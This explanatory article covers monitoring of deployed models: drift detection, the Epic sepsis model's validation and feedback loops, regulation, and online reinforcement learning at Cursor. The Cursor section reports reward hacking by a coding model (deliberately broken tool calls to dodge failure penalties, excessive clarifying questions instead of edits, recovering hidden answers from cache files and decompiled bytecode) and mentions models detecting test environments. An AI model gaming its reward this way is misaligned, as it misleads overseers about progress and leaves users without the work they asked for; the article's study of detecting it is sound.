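After a repair, the operator can make a CUSUM chart more sensitive by starting the sum at h/2 instead of zero. According to the textbook chapter, this cuts the average delay in detecting a one-standard-deviation shift from 10.4 values to 6.4, while the average run before a false alarm falls only from 465 values to 430. The same setting would be sensible after retraining, when a new fault is most likely.

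### Drift without harm, and harm without drift

A drift alarm can correctly signal a change in the data that does not make the model less accurate. Suppose that a model is right for 95% of younger customers and 85% of older ones, and that the share of younger customers doubles from 30% to 60%. The PSI for age is 0.38, well above every common threshold. But overall accuracy rises from 88% to 91%, because most customers now belong to the group for which the model is more accurate.

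Drift detectors can also miss a drop in accuracy. Suppose a shop's model predicts that visitors who look at an item twice will buy it and that those who look once will not. Of 200 visitors, 100 look twice and 90 of them buy, while 100 look once and 10 of them buy. The model is right 180 times, or 90%. Then a competitor cuts its prices, and people start looking twice to compare. Of the next 200 visitors, 100 still look twice, but only 20 of them buy, while 10 of the 100 who look once still buy. The model is now right 110 times, or 55%. The distribution of its inputs has not changed, so both PSI and KS are zero.

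*When to Trust a PFN* (2026) found both patterns when it tested TabPFN, a large pre-trained model for tabular data, on datasets whose inputs had shifted. After the shift, accuracy was 9.5 percentage points higher on Adult Income, the census data that Singh used, and 83.5 points lower on Covertype, a dataset of forest types. The paper counts a shift as harmful only if accuracy falls by more than about 4.8 points, the largest drop it attributes to chance with 1,280 test records. By that standard, an alarm on the census data would have been false, even though the inputs had changed.

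*Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) covers the opposite case. It used simulated data and changed how one field affects the outcome without changing the distribution of the inputs. The model's precision fell from 0.78 to below 0.70. Three kinds of drift monitor, including KS, gave no reliable alarm, and the few alarms they raised were just as likely before the change as after it. Because the experiment was designed to produce this situation, it shows that monitors can miss such a change but not how often they do so in deployment. The survey by Leest and colleagues cites practitioners who report both situations in live systems, but it doesn't count them either.

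Newer monitors are designed to distinguish changes in the inputs from changes in how the inputs relate to the correct answers. *What Changed?* (2026) describes one that compares two sets of data and reports each kind of change separately. The paper also tests WATCH, an earlier monitor that examines records one at a time. On STAGGER, an artificial benchmark with abrupt changes, WATCH raised an alarm within 34 to 51 records, much sooner than monitors that wait for a whole batch. In a live system, though, the wait for labels would add to that delay.

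A team with some correct answers can test directly for harm instead of drift. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) defines a shift as harmful when the model's average error rises above its original level by more than a chosen tolerance. A change in the inputs therefore doesn't warrant an alarm if the error stays within that tolerance.

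This can be affordable even when most answers arrive late, if people can judge individual cases. Suppose a company pays staff to check 50 randomly chosen predictions a day for a model that is normally right 90% of the time. Chance alone gives the measured daily accuracy a standard deviation of about 4 percentage points. A drop in true accuracy to 80% would be a shift of about 2.4 standard deviations, which the CUSUM chart above would typically detect in three or four days. With 50 records a day, the PSI detector in Singh's experiment would have raised an alarm on each of those days, but it also did so when nothing was wrong.

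## A hospital sepsis warning model and the rules for monitoring such systems

Checking a sample of predictions by hand works only if the checker can find out the right answer. This is difficult in a hospital, because a good warning leads to treatment, and the treatment may prevent the illness the model predicted. The best-documented case concerns sepsis, an extreme reaction to infection that damages the body's organs. Sepsis accounts for a third of hospital deaths in the US, according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024).

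Epic Systems, whose software holds the medical records of more than half of American patients, released the Epic Sepsis Model in 2018. The first version was a logistic regression, which adds up weighted items from a patient's record and converts the sum into a risk of sepsis. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* reports that Epic fitted the model to more than 400,000 patient visits at three health systems between 2013 and 2015.

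The model scored each patient from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. Karandeep Singh, who headed the committee overseeing such tools at the University of Michigan's hospitals, explains in the university's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* that the score is the percent chance of sepsis within six hours. Michigan's staff received an alert when a patient's score reached 6, and many other hospitals set the threshold at 5 or 6. The model therefore monitors patients, and a hospital needs a second monitor to raise alarms about the model itself.

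### The first independent test

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) published what they described as the first independent test of the model, in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. They studied 27,697 patients admitted to Michigan Medicine, the university's health system, between December 2018 and October 2019. These patients had 38,455 hospital stays, which the published totals divide as follows:

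| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert (score of 6 or more) | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model caught 33% of sepsis cases (843 of 2,552), and 12% of its alerts were correct (843 of 6,971). Since 6.6% of all stays involved sepsis, a flagged patient was less than twice as likely as an average one to have it. Its AUC (area under the curve), a measure of how well it ranked patients with sepsis above those without, was 0.63. Epic's own documents gave an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*.

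Even when an alert was correct, doctors often already knew the patient had sepsis. Of the 843 correctly flagged patients, only 183 had not received antibiotics in time. Staff would have had to look at about 38 flagged patients to find one for whom the alert might have changed the treatment.

In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Singh attributes the gap to different definitions of sepsis and of when it starts, not to a miscalculation by Epic. He calls Epic's definition, which is based on billing codes, imprecise.

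A later Michigan study of 77,000 patients found that the model's AUC depended heavily on when the predictions were made. It was 0.87 with predictions from the whole hospital stay, 0.62 with only those made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and 0.53 with only those made before a doctor ordered a blood culture, the usual test for an infection in the blood. The last figure is barely better than chance. The model used antibiotic orders as an input, so part of what it detected was probably the doctors' own suspicion.

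A watchdog that tracked the AUC over whole hospital stays would have reported a good score of 0.87 indefinitely. Hundreds of hospitals had adopted the model by the time the independent test appeared in June 2021, about three years after the model was released.

### Counting alerts in spring 2020

Michigan had already switched the alerts off once by then. In April 2020, three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 patient arrived, nurses reported more alerts than they could handle, and the hospital paused them. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, later measured what had happened at Michigan and three other health systems. They counted at most one alert per patient per day:

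| Week starting (days after first COVID-19 case) | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| −21 | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| 0 | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| 7 | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| 14 | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| 21 | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| 35 | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

A very simple watchdog could have found this problem. Suppose it had used the eight weeks before the first case as reference data and raised an alarm at three standard deviations above their average. The threshold for the share of patients with an alert would have been about 10.3%, which the share passed in the week starting on day 7. The threshold for the number of alerts would have been about 1,047 a day, which the number did not pass until the week starting on day 21. The number rose later because the hospitals were emptying at the same time.

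So an alarm on the share could have come a week or two before the nurses' complaints led to the pause. But a single hospital's figures vary more than the combined total for 24 hospitals, so its threshold would have to be looser.

Neither metric shows whether the additional alerts were wrong. Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, which removed many relatively healthy patients. If the number of alerts had stayed at 953 while the number of patients fell to 6,634, the share would still have risen from 9% to 14%. The rest of the rise came from an extra 410 alerts a day. These may have been false, or the remaining patients may have been ill enough to justify them. Determining which requires outcome labels (records of which patients developed sepsis), and Wong, Cao and colleagues state that they did not evaluate accuracy.

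Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021), in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, are more definite, calling the alerts spurious. They write that the pandemic changed the relation between fever and bacterial sepsis, which would be concept drift. This is plausible, since COVID-19 causes fever without a bacterial infection. But the letter gives no accuracy figures, and Singh is an author of both papers. The hospital was right to pause the alerts either way, because nurses who can't keep up with them will miss the correct ones too.

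### The revised model

Epic released a second version in 2022. It replaces the weighted sum with a large set of decision trees, and each health system trains it on its own patients before use. By August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organisations still had the original, according to Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. They tested the new version on 227,091 patient visits at four health systems:

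| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score at which it catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of flagged patients with sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out of the test | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

The new version did better at every site than the original, which had an AUC between 0.65 and 0.84 on the same patients. The new version still had an AUC of 0.80 to 0.90 when the team counted only predictions made before a doctor had ordered antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test (another blood test used for sepsis).

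The test in the last row of the table left out patients who developed sepsis in the first hour and had no blood count available, because Epic advises against using scores from that hour without one. These patients were 30% of the cases at Michigan, so catching 60% of the remaining 70% means catching 42% of all cases.

The thresholds also differ a lot between hospitals. A hospital like Michigan that copied Emory's threshold of 37 would miss many more cases than it expected. In the test, accuracy was lower at the two sites that treat only the most complex cases. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the original model had also done worse where patients had more illnesses at once.

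False alerts are still a burden, because staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case of sepsis that would begin within 12 hours. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours reduces the total but doesn't make the remaining alerts more accurate.

Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran the new version for over five months in 2024 at Mass General Brigham, a group of hospitals in the northeastern US. The computer stored the scores without showing them to staff, so the model could not influence treatment. The team calculated the AUC weekly and found no drift.

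They also compared the same scores with three official definitions of sepsis. The AUC was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94 depending on the definition, and the number of cases ranged from 2,366 to 5,832. A hospital that changed its definition could therefore see its AUC shift by up to 0.09 even if the model and patients stayed the same. Finlayson and colleagues note that differences in what insurers pay have also led to a measurable rise in recorded sepsis diagnoses.

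### A model that ranks well but overstates every risk

Dutta and colleagues warn that a score of 60 in the new version does not mean a 60% risk. The AUC can't detect this kind of error because it measures discrimination, or how well a model ranks patients who will get sepsis above those who won't. Calibration is how well predicted risks match observed frequencies. If a model is well calibrated, about 20 of every 100 patients with a predicted risk of 20% get sepsis.

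Here is an invented model that gives every patient exactly twice the true risk:

| Group | Patients | Predicted risk | Sepsis cases | Observed risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 700 | 4% | 14 | 2% |
| Medium | 200 | 20% | 20 | 10% |
| High | 100 | 60% | 30 | 30% |

The AUC is 0.79. If the hospital halves every prediction, the AUC is still 0.79, because the order of the patients stays the same.

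Doubling the risk estimates does change the alerts, though. Suppose the hospital wants an alert for any patient with a risk above 15%. With correct estimates, the model would flag only the high group, and 30 of 100 alerts would be right. With doubled estimates, it also flags the medium group, and 50 of 300 alerts are right. Staff get three times as many alerts, and the share that is correct falls from 30% to 17%.

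A basic calibration check compares the sum of the predicted risks with the number of cases. The model predicted 28 + 40 + 60 = 128 cases, and there were 64. This suggests that the hospital could fix the model by halving its scores, which is much easier than retraining it. Errors in different groups can cancel out in the total, so the hospital should also compare predicted and actual cases within each group.

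Researchers often summarise calibration in one number, the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between predicted and observed risk, weighted by group size. In the example it is 0.7 × 2 + 0.2 × 10 + 0.1 × 30 = 6.4 percentage points. This looks small even though the model doubles every risk, because most patients are in the low group, where doubling adds only two points. Dutta and colleagues found an error of 5 points under the definition on which they had trained the model, which is large because only 2.9% of patients had sepsis under that definition.

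### When treatment changes the record

Both metrics depend on knowing who would have become ill without treatment. Suppose a model flags 100 patients who would all develop sepsis, and early treatment prevents 60 of the cases. The hospital's records show 40 correct alerts and 60 false ones. All 100 alerts were correct, but the model's measured accuracy is 40%, and it would be even lower if treatment prevented more cases.

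Retraining makes this worse. The new model learns that patients with these signs get sepsis only 40% of the time, because the records don't show that the alert and treatment prevented other cases. If the alert threshold is 50%, the model stops warning about such patients. Doctors then treat fewer of them early, and more of them get sepsis. The next retraining may restore the warnings, but only after patients have been harmed.

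*Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) simulated how treating flagged patients affects the measured AUC of a published hospital model whose true AUC was 0.86. The simulation assumed that staff treated a share of the flagged patients who would otherwise have gone untreated, and that treatment prevented a share of the bad outcomes. As both shares approached 100%, the measured AUC fell to 0.24, although the model had not changed. An AUC below 0.5 means that patients with higher scores tended to do better than those with lower scores, as expected if every alert leads to a cure. Real treatment is less effective, so the distortion in a real hospital would be smaller.

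For sepsis, alerts can also make a model look more accurate than it is. In the definition that Wong, Currey and colleagues used, a patient counts as having a suspected infection only if a doctor orders a culture and gives antibiotics. An alert may prompt a doctor to do both for a patient whose organs are failing for some other reason. The record then shows sepsis, and the alert counts as correct. The researchers acknowledge that this may have inflated the model's accuracy, but note that the rate of sepsis stayed at its historical level after the new version arrived, and that the hospitals had already been getting alerts from the old one. This is somewhat reassuring, but the rate would also stay level if the alerts prevented some cases and caused a similar number of patients without sepsis to be recorded as having it.

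A high AUC after release also doesn't prove that a model benefits patients. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a hospital that used to offer radiotherapy to all patients with a certain advanced cancer. A new model predicts shorter survival for those with fast-growing tumours, so the hospital stops treating them to spare them the side effects. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so these patients now die sooner, as the model predicted, and its AUC rises.

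The paper's mathematical results cover a simple case with one treatment and two groups of patients. If a hospital used to treat nobody and now treats the high-risk group, a falling AUC means the model is helping. The paper also proves that a model which is well calibrated both before and after release has not changed any outcomes, so it was no use for deciding on treatment. An operator who assumes every fall in accuracy is a fault could therefore remove a model that works.

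### Ways to recover the missing answers

The most direct remedy is to withhold the alerts for a random sample of patients and measure the model's accuracy on them. Suppose that a hospital flags 1,000 patients a year, that 12% of them are developing sepsis, and that it withholds one alert in ten. Staff would get no warning about roughly 12 patients with sepsis a year. The hospital could then estimate the alerts' accuracy with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points, so a true figure of 12% could come out as 6% or 18%. Withholding more alerts would improve the estimate but leave more patients without a warning.

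Ansari and colleagues object that once an alert has become part of normal care, withholding it may put patients at risk. Whether it does depends on whether the alert helps. Dutta and colleagues know of only one study suggesting that alerts from Epic's model do. The study found 44% lower odds of death from sepsis after one hospital introduced the alerts, but it compared two periods and identified sepsis from billing codes, so the later period may have included milder cases. While the benefit is this uncertain, a randomized trial with ethical approval seems easier to justify than giving everyone an untested alert. If the trial shows that the alerts save lives, withholding them becomes harder to justify.

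A silent run before release avoids most of the problem, because nobody depends on the alerts yet. But its results gradually go out of date. Results from 2019, for example, would have been of little use in April 2020.

The second remedy, causal adjustment, estimates how many cases the alerts prevented and adds them back. Ansari and colleagues derive this formula for the share of alerts that were right:

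true share = recorded share − (effect of the model on the illness rate) / (share of patients flagged).

Suppose the 100 flagged patients were among 1,000 in the hospital, so the model flagged 10% of patients. The alerts prevented 60 cases, which lowered the overall rate by 6 percentage points. The true share is 40% + 6%/10% = 100%, which is correct.

The hospital doesn't know that the number was 60 and has to estimate it from how many more patients received treatment and how well the treatment works. If it estimates 30 instead, the formula gives 70%. Doctors also tend to treat sicker patients, so a simple comparison of treated and untreated patients is misleading. No test can confirm that the hospital has accounted for every such difference. The method worked well in simulations, where Ansari and colleagues knew the true answers. So far it handles only one prediction per patient, while Epic's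 model makes one every 15 minutes.

The formula isn't necessary for patients who got no alert, because their records show what would have happened without the model, as long as the model affects care only through its alerts. A hospital can track how many of these patients develop sepsis. A rise would be a warning sign, though it could come from either a worse model or sicker patients. This metric does not measure false alerts.

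Hospitals can also ask clinicians to review a sample of records and judge whether each patient was developing sepsis. A doctor can recognise an infection that antibiotics stopped early, which an automatic definition may miss. Unlike withholding alerts, this method doesn't deprive any patient of a warning. If each review takes 20 minutes, 200 records would take about 67 hours. The reviewers should not see the model's scores, which could influence them. Even then, they can only guess what would have happened to a treated patient without treatment.

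An earlier outcome can sometimes stand in for the final one. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* suggests checking a model of 30-day survival against five-day survival, which shortens the detection delay. This doesn't solve the treatment problem, since treatment also affects five-day survival.

### How many hospitals check their models

Wong, Currey and colleagues write that health systems commonly adopt sepsis tools without testing them on their own patients. They cite a 2023 survey reported by Nong and colleagues (2025) in *Current use and evaluation of artificial intelligence and predictive models in US hospitals*. About 65% of the hospitals used predictive models. Of those, 61% had tested the models' accuracy on their own patients and 44% had tested for bias.

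These figures probably overstate how many hospitals monitor their models, because a hospital could answer yes after a single test. One test before release would have missed the surge in alerts in 2020. The answers are also self-reported and don't show how good the tests were or whether anybody acted on the results. The published tests of Epic's model come mostly from large health systems with research staff, and a small hospital may not have anyone who could repeat them.

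Hospitals also have little agreed guidance on monitoring. *Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care*, a literature review, calls for more research and guidance on how to do it in practice.

### What regulators require

In the US, a company that makes a significant change to an authorised medical device normally has to apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) again. That would be slow for a model that needs regular retraining. In December 2022 Congress allowed the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan, which describes future changes to a device. The company can make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan.

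Under the FDA's final guidance on predetermined change control plans for AI, published in December 2024, a plan should have three parts: a description of the changes the company intends to make, a protocol for each change, and an assessment of the benefits and risks. The protocol covers the data, the retraining, the tests that the new version must pass and how the update will reach users. The maker of a sepsis model might propose to retrain it every year at each hospital and to release the new version only if its AUC has not fallen and its calibration error is below a stated limit.

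The company chooses the metrics and limits, and the FDA decides whether they are good enough. This division is sensible because the right limits for a sepsis model would make no sense for software that reads X-rays. But such a plan governs changes the company makes to its model, so if the model stays the same and the patients change, as in April 2020, the plan does not by itself ensure that anyone notices. A test on recent records can also give the wrong result if earlier alerts have altered them, so a good plan has to specify how to count treated patients. The plans apply only to software that the FDA regulates as a medical device, which excludes some tools that support doctors' decisions.

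The EU's AI Act covers monitoring more directly. As adopted in 2024, Article 72 requires the provider of a high-risk system, usually the company that developed it, to have a monitoring plan and to collect and analyse data on its performance throughout its lifetime. The data must allow the provider to check that the system still meets the Act's requirements, including those on accuracy. Where relevant, the provider must also analyse how the system interacts with other AI systems. Article 26 requires organisations that use a high-risk system, such as hospitals, to monitor it according to its instructions and to inform the provider where relevant.

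These duties do not apply yet. An amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The later date applies to AI in products already covered by EU safety laws, which would probably include a sepsis model sold as a medical device.

Article 72 requires monitoring to be proportionate to the technology and its risks, but it doesn't specify a metric, threshold or frequency. A provider could therefore choose to track the AUC over whole hospital stays, the metric that made Epic's first model look much better than it was. Article 15 requires the provider to state the system's accuracy and the metrics used to measure it in the instructions, so a hospital can at least see which metric the provider chose and ask for a better one.

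Article 15 also covers high-risk systems that continue to learn after release. Providers must eliminate or reduce "as far as possible" the risk that biased outputs influence the system's later inputs (feedback loops), and must take suitable measures against any loops that remain. Providers can choose the measures, and the Act does not require a particular test for feedback loops. Withholding some alerts, adjusting for treatment or having clinicians review the training records could all qualify as measures.

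It is less clear whether the rule applies to a model like Epic's, which stays fixed between trainings. Its alerts still change which patients develop sepsis, and the next version may learn from those patients' records. This is the same feedback loop as in a system that updates itself every night, only slower. But a provider could argue that a model retrained by hand once a year does not "continue to learn".

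## A coding assistant retrained every few hours on its users' reactions

Cursor, a company that makes a code editor with built-in AI, releases a model, collects users' reactions to it, trains a new version on them and releases that, all within a few hours. A hospital's sepsis model also learns from records that its own alerts have changed, but its next version may be a year away. At Cursor, a watchdog program has very little time to find a fault before the next version learns from the fault's effects.

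Cursor has described this process for two products. Tab suggests the next edit while a programmer types. Composer is an agent that can read files, run commands and change code to carry out a request.

### From a keypress to a new model

Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explains the loop for Tab, which handled over 400 million requests a day. A programmer accepts a suggestion by pressing the Tab key. In a simplified version of Cursor's scheme, an accepted suggestion earns a reward of 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns zero. If the probability of acceptance is p, the average reward for showing a suggestion is

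0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance is worth showing because it earns an average reward of 0.15. One with a 10% chance loses 0.15 on average, so the model does better by showing nothing. The real reward also depends on the suggestion's size.

The training program then changes the model's fitted numbers, θ, in the direction that raises the average reward J:

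∇J(θ) = E[∇ log π(a | s, θ) · R(s, a)].

Here s is the state of the code, a is the model's action, π is the probability that the model chooses that action, and R is the reward. In words, suggestions become more likely if they earned a reward and less likely if they lost one.

The average in this formula has to be taken over actions chosen by the current model. Reactions to the old model can't be used after an update, so Cursor has to release the new model and collect reactions to it before updating again. In September 2025, the release and collection took 1.5 to 2 hours.

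Jain reports that the resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. If the 28% is relative, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed, because 0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01. For example, users who had accepted 30 of every 100 suggestions would now see 79 and still accept about 30. Programmers find unwanted suggestions distracting, so this is an improvement, but it came more from leaving out bad suggestions than from making additional good ones.

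Composer's loop is longer. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, published in March 2026, describe these steps:

1. The editor records how users respond to the current version, over billions of tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes).
2. Cursor's servers turn the responses into rewards.
3. A training program adjusts the model accordingly.
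4. The new version goes through a set of tests, including the company's own benchmark, CursorBench.
5. If the tests show no significant decline, Cursor releases the new version, and its users supply the next batch.

The whole cycle takes about five hours. Cursor also trains its models on simulated tasks, but a simulated computer is much easier to build than a simulated user. The simulated computer still has to be convincing. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Cursor's Federico Cassano says a model can sometimes work out that it is running in a fake environment.

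Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 in an A/B test, giving them to different users at the same time. Edits by the improved version remained in the code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and response times fell by 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues don't give the number of users, the length of the test or a margin of error. The effects also seem small. If one reply in ten drew a complaint before, a 3.13% reduction would prevent about three complaints per 1,000 replies.

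All these figures come from Cursor. Its next major report, *Introducing Composer 2.5*, contains no newer results from live training. The Indian Express article *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks* (2026), which dates that release to 18 May, relies on Cursor's description of the training.

### When the metric becomes the reward

A model can usually raise a metric in several ways, and doing better work is only one of them. Observing the metric doesn't push the model towards the other ways, but training on it makes any behaviour that raises the metric more likely, whether or not the work improves. The metric may still rise because the model is better, but a rise is no longer good evidence of that. Researchers use the term "reward hacking" for behaviour that raises the metric without improving the work.

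Jackson and colleagues describe two cases. Composer calls tools, for example to read a file, and sometimes formats a call incorrectly. Cursor's training program originally discarded attempts that contained an invalid call, so those attempts could not count against Composer. Composer therefore learned to make invalid calls deliberately when it was likely to fail at a task.

Training would favour broken calls on hard tasks because they avoid the penalty for failure. Suppose the reward is 1 for success and −1 for failure, and the model has a 20% chance of success. A real attempt earns 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 on average, while a broken call earns zero. As the model makes more broken calls on hard tasks, failures disappear from the training data and the average reward rises, so a chart of the reward would show steady progress. Cursor fixed the problem by counting broken calls as failures.

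In the other case, part of the reward depended on the edits that Composer made. Composer received no penalty for code it did not write, so it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of attempting risky edits. Any single question was hard to fault, because a good assistant does ask when a request is ambiguous. But nothing in the reward discouraged asking too often, and the share of replies with an edit fell steeply. Cursor noticed the drop through monitoring and changed the reward.

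A very simple watchdog could have raised that alarm, since it would only need to count replies and edits. The editing rate was a useful check because it was not a training target. If Cursor had responded by adding a reward for every edit, the model might have started making unnecessary edits, and the rate would no longer have been a useful check.

Composer 2.5 found more elaborate shortcuts on artificial tasks. One kind of task removes a feature from a program and rewards the model for writing it again. Cursor reports that the model used a leftover cache file to reconstruct a deleted function's signature (its name and inputs). In another task, it decompiled Java bytecode, the compiled form of a program, to recover the interface of an outside library. Cursor found these cases with monitoring tools that are AI agents, which are much more complex than a counter.

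Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with in live training, because real users want the work done and will object if it isn't. This is partly convincing, since a user would soon notice an assistant that kept asking questions. But users can only object to what they notice, and a hidden security flaw may stay in the code for years. Jackson and colleagues also say their argument holds only if the reward truly captures what users want, and in both of their own cases it did not.

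GitHub had a related problem with its rival assistant, Copilot, though without any dramatic cheating. According to GitHub's *The road to better completions*, the company first optimised Copilot for the highest acceptance rate, then realised that this could favour many short, simple suggestions. It now also counts the characters that users accept and keep. Ten suggestions of 5 characters with a 60% acceptance rate leave 30 characters in the code, while three suggestions of 60 characters with a 33% rate leave 60.

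A company can also base the reward on a source other than its users. For another Copilot model, GitHub designed a grader, a separate program that judges the quality of suggested edits. User reactions could then serve as an independent check, as long as nobody trained the model on them. The model may learn to exploit the grader instead, but user reactions would be more likely to reveal the problem.

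Even a metric outside the reward loses some independence if engineers use it to choose which versions to release. With a new version every five hours, a team would use a benchmark to approve or reject up to 34 versions a week. Some bad versions will pass by luck, and if the team always kept the highest scorer, that version's score would overstate its quality. Cursor appears to use its tests only to block versions that score worse, which is less of a problem.

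### Acceptance, surviving edits, complaints and departures

An operator can choose among several reactions, and each can improve for a bad reason:

| Metric | Typical wait | How it can improve without better work |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance rate | Seconds | The assistant offers only short, obvious suggestions |
| Share of edits that survive | An hour or more | It avoids difficult edits, or nobody reads the code |
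| Complaint rate | Until the next message | Unhappy users leave instead of complaining |
| User abandonment | Until a time limit expires | It holds back part of the answer so that users stay |

Surviving edits are probably the best of these for a coding assistant, because users think more about whether to keep code than about pressing a key. But they take longer to measure. Jackson and colleagues say Composer currently gets most of its feedback within an hour, and they expect future agents to work alone for hours at a time. Feedback will then be clearer, because the user will be judging a finished piece of work, but it will also be less frequent, so a watchdog will take longer to detect a problem.

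A drop in complaints is harder to interpret than a complaint, because it can mean that unhappy users have left. Suppose that 100 unhappy users send 30 complaints a week and half of those users cancel their subscriptions. Complaints then fall to about 15 a week only because the product lost customers. A watchdog therefore needs to track the number of active users as well as complaints. Training a model to increase approval is no safer than training it to reduce complaints, as OpenAI found with a GPT-4o update in 2025.

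User abandonment is the most ambiguous reaction. Someone who searches for tomorrow's weather can read the forecast on the results page and leave without clicking. Search engines long treated a search without a click as a failure, because the user had apparently found nothing worth opening. In 2009, Li, Huffman and Tokuda at Google introduced the term "good abandonment" for cases where the results page itself answers the user's question. They found that it could account for a significant portion of abandoned searches and was more common on phones than on computers.

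Here is an invented example for an assistant, with 1,000 conversations before and after an update:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Left after one reply, with the answer | 180 | 280 |
| Left after one reply, having given up | 120 | 80 |
| Continued | 700 | 640 |
| Abandonment rate | 30% | 36% |

The update is good, since a third fewer people gave up. But a watchdog with a threshold of 35% raises an alarm, and a team that followed the metric might roll the update back. Training the model to reduce abandonment would be worse, because the model could do that by leaving answers incomplete.

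What people do after they leave can help separate the two groups. A programmer who got what they wanted may keep the code and run it successfully, while one who gave up may undo the edit, rephrase the request, or write the function by hand. None of these signs is certain, so it would be sensible to ask a small sample of users directly whether they got what they wanted and compare their answers with the signs.

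Treating silence as rejection causes the same problem on a much shorter timescale. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open imitation of Cursor's method that records a suggestion as rejected if the user makes another edit or doesn't press Tab within 10 seconds. A programmer who spends 12 seconds reading a long suggestion is therefore recorded as rejecting it. Over many updates, this could teach the model to prefer suggestions that people can read quickly. Huyen notes that most recommender systems also get no explicit rejections.

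### Testing each prediction before learning from it

A model that trains on all its live data leaves no fresh data for testing. The usual solution is to set some aside, but this wastes training examples and the test set soon becomes old. Progressive validation avoids both problems by using every example twice, in a fixed order:

1. The live model makes a prediction, and the system stores it.
2. The outcome arrives, and the system scores the stored prediction.
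3. Only then does the model train on the example.

The score is fair because the model had not seen the answer when it made the prediction. McMahan and colleagues used this method in Google's 2013 paper *Ad Click Prediction*, for a model that estimated how likely people were to click on an advert. It took almost no extra computation, because the training program already had to compute the predictions. It also let them break the results down by country or subject and test on all their data, which makes small changes easier to detect.

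They warn against reading too much into the absolute score. They measured log loss, which is −ln(p), where p is the probability that the model gave to what actually happened. Suppose a model knows the true click probability of every advert. If that probability is always 50%, its average log loss is 0.69. If it is always 2%, the average is

−0.02 ln(0.02) − 0.98 ln(0.98) = 0.098.

Two models can both be as good as possible even though one has a loss seven times higher, because its task is less predictable. If an advertiser with a very low click rate joins the system, the overall loss can fall without any improvement in the model. It is therefore better to compare two models by scoring them on the same traffic.

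Labels can arrive after the model has changed. If clicks take an hour to arrive and the model updates every ten minutes, it will have updated several times before a prediction can be scored. The system has to store the model's version number with each prediction, or it will attribute the result to the wrong version. The score at noon also describes the 11 a.m. model, so it won't reflect a bad update released at 11:30.

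Progressive validation avoids testing a model on its training data, but it doesn't fix a bad metric. If Cursor had used it on Composer with the original rewards, the scores would still have missed the broken tool calls, because Cursor's program discarded them before scoring.

### Comparing with last week, or with a fixed point

Suppose an assistant completes 80% of tasks correctly, and small faults in its training reduce this by 0.3 percentage points a week. A watchdog raises an alarm when accuracy is at least 1 percentage point below the accuracy in its reference data.

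| Week | Accuracy | Below last week | Below week 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79.7% | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 79.4% | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 79.1% | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 78.8% | 0.3 | 1.2 (alarm) |
| 20 | 74.0% | 0.3 | 6.0 |

Like Google's day-to-day data checks, the comparison with last week misses the slow change, even after 20 weeks, when the assistant has lost 6 points. The comparison with the fixed reference raises an alarm in week 4. A comparison with the level k weeks ago detects a steady loss only if k times the weekly loss reaches the threshold. Comparing with four weeks ago would detect this loss (4 × 0.3 = 1.2 points) but would miss a loss of 0.2 points a week.

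Frequent releases weaken the moving comparison further. With 34 versions a week, a weekly loss of 0.3 points is less than 0.01 points per version. A test on 1,000 tasks has a random error of more than 1 point at this level of accuracy, so a release test that compares each version only with the one before cannot detect such a small loss.

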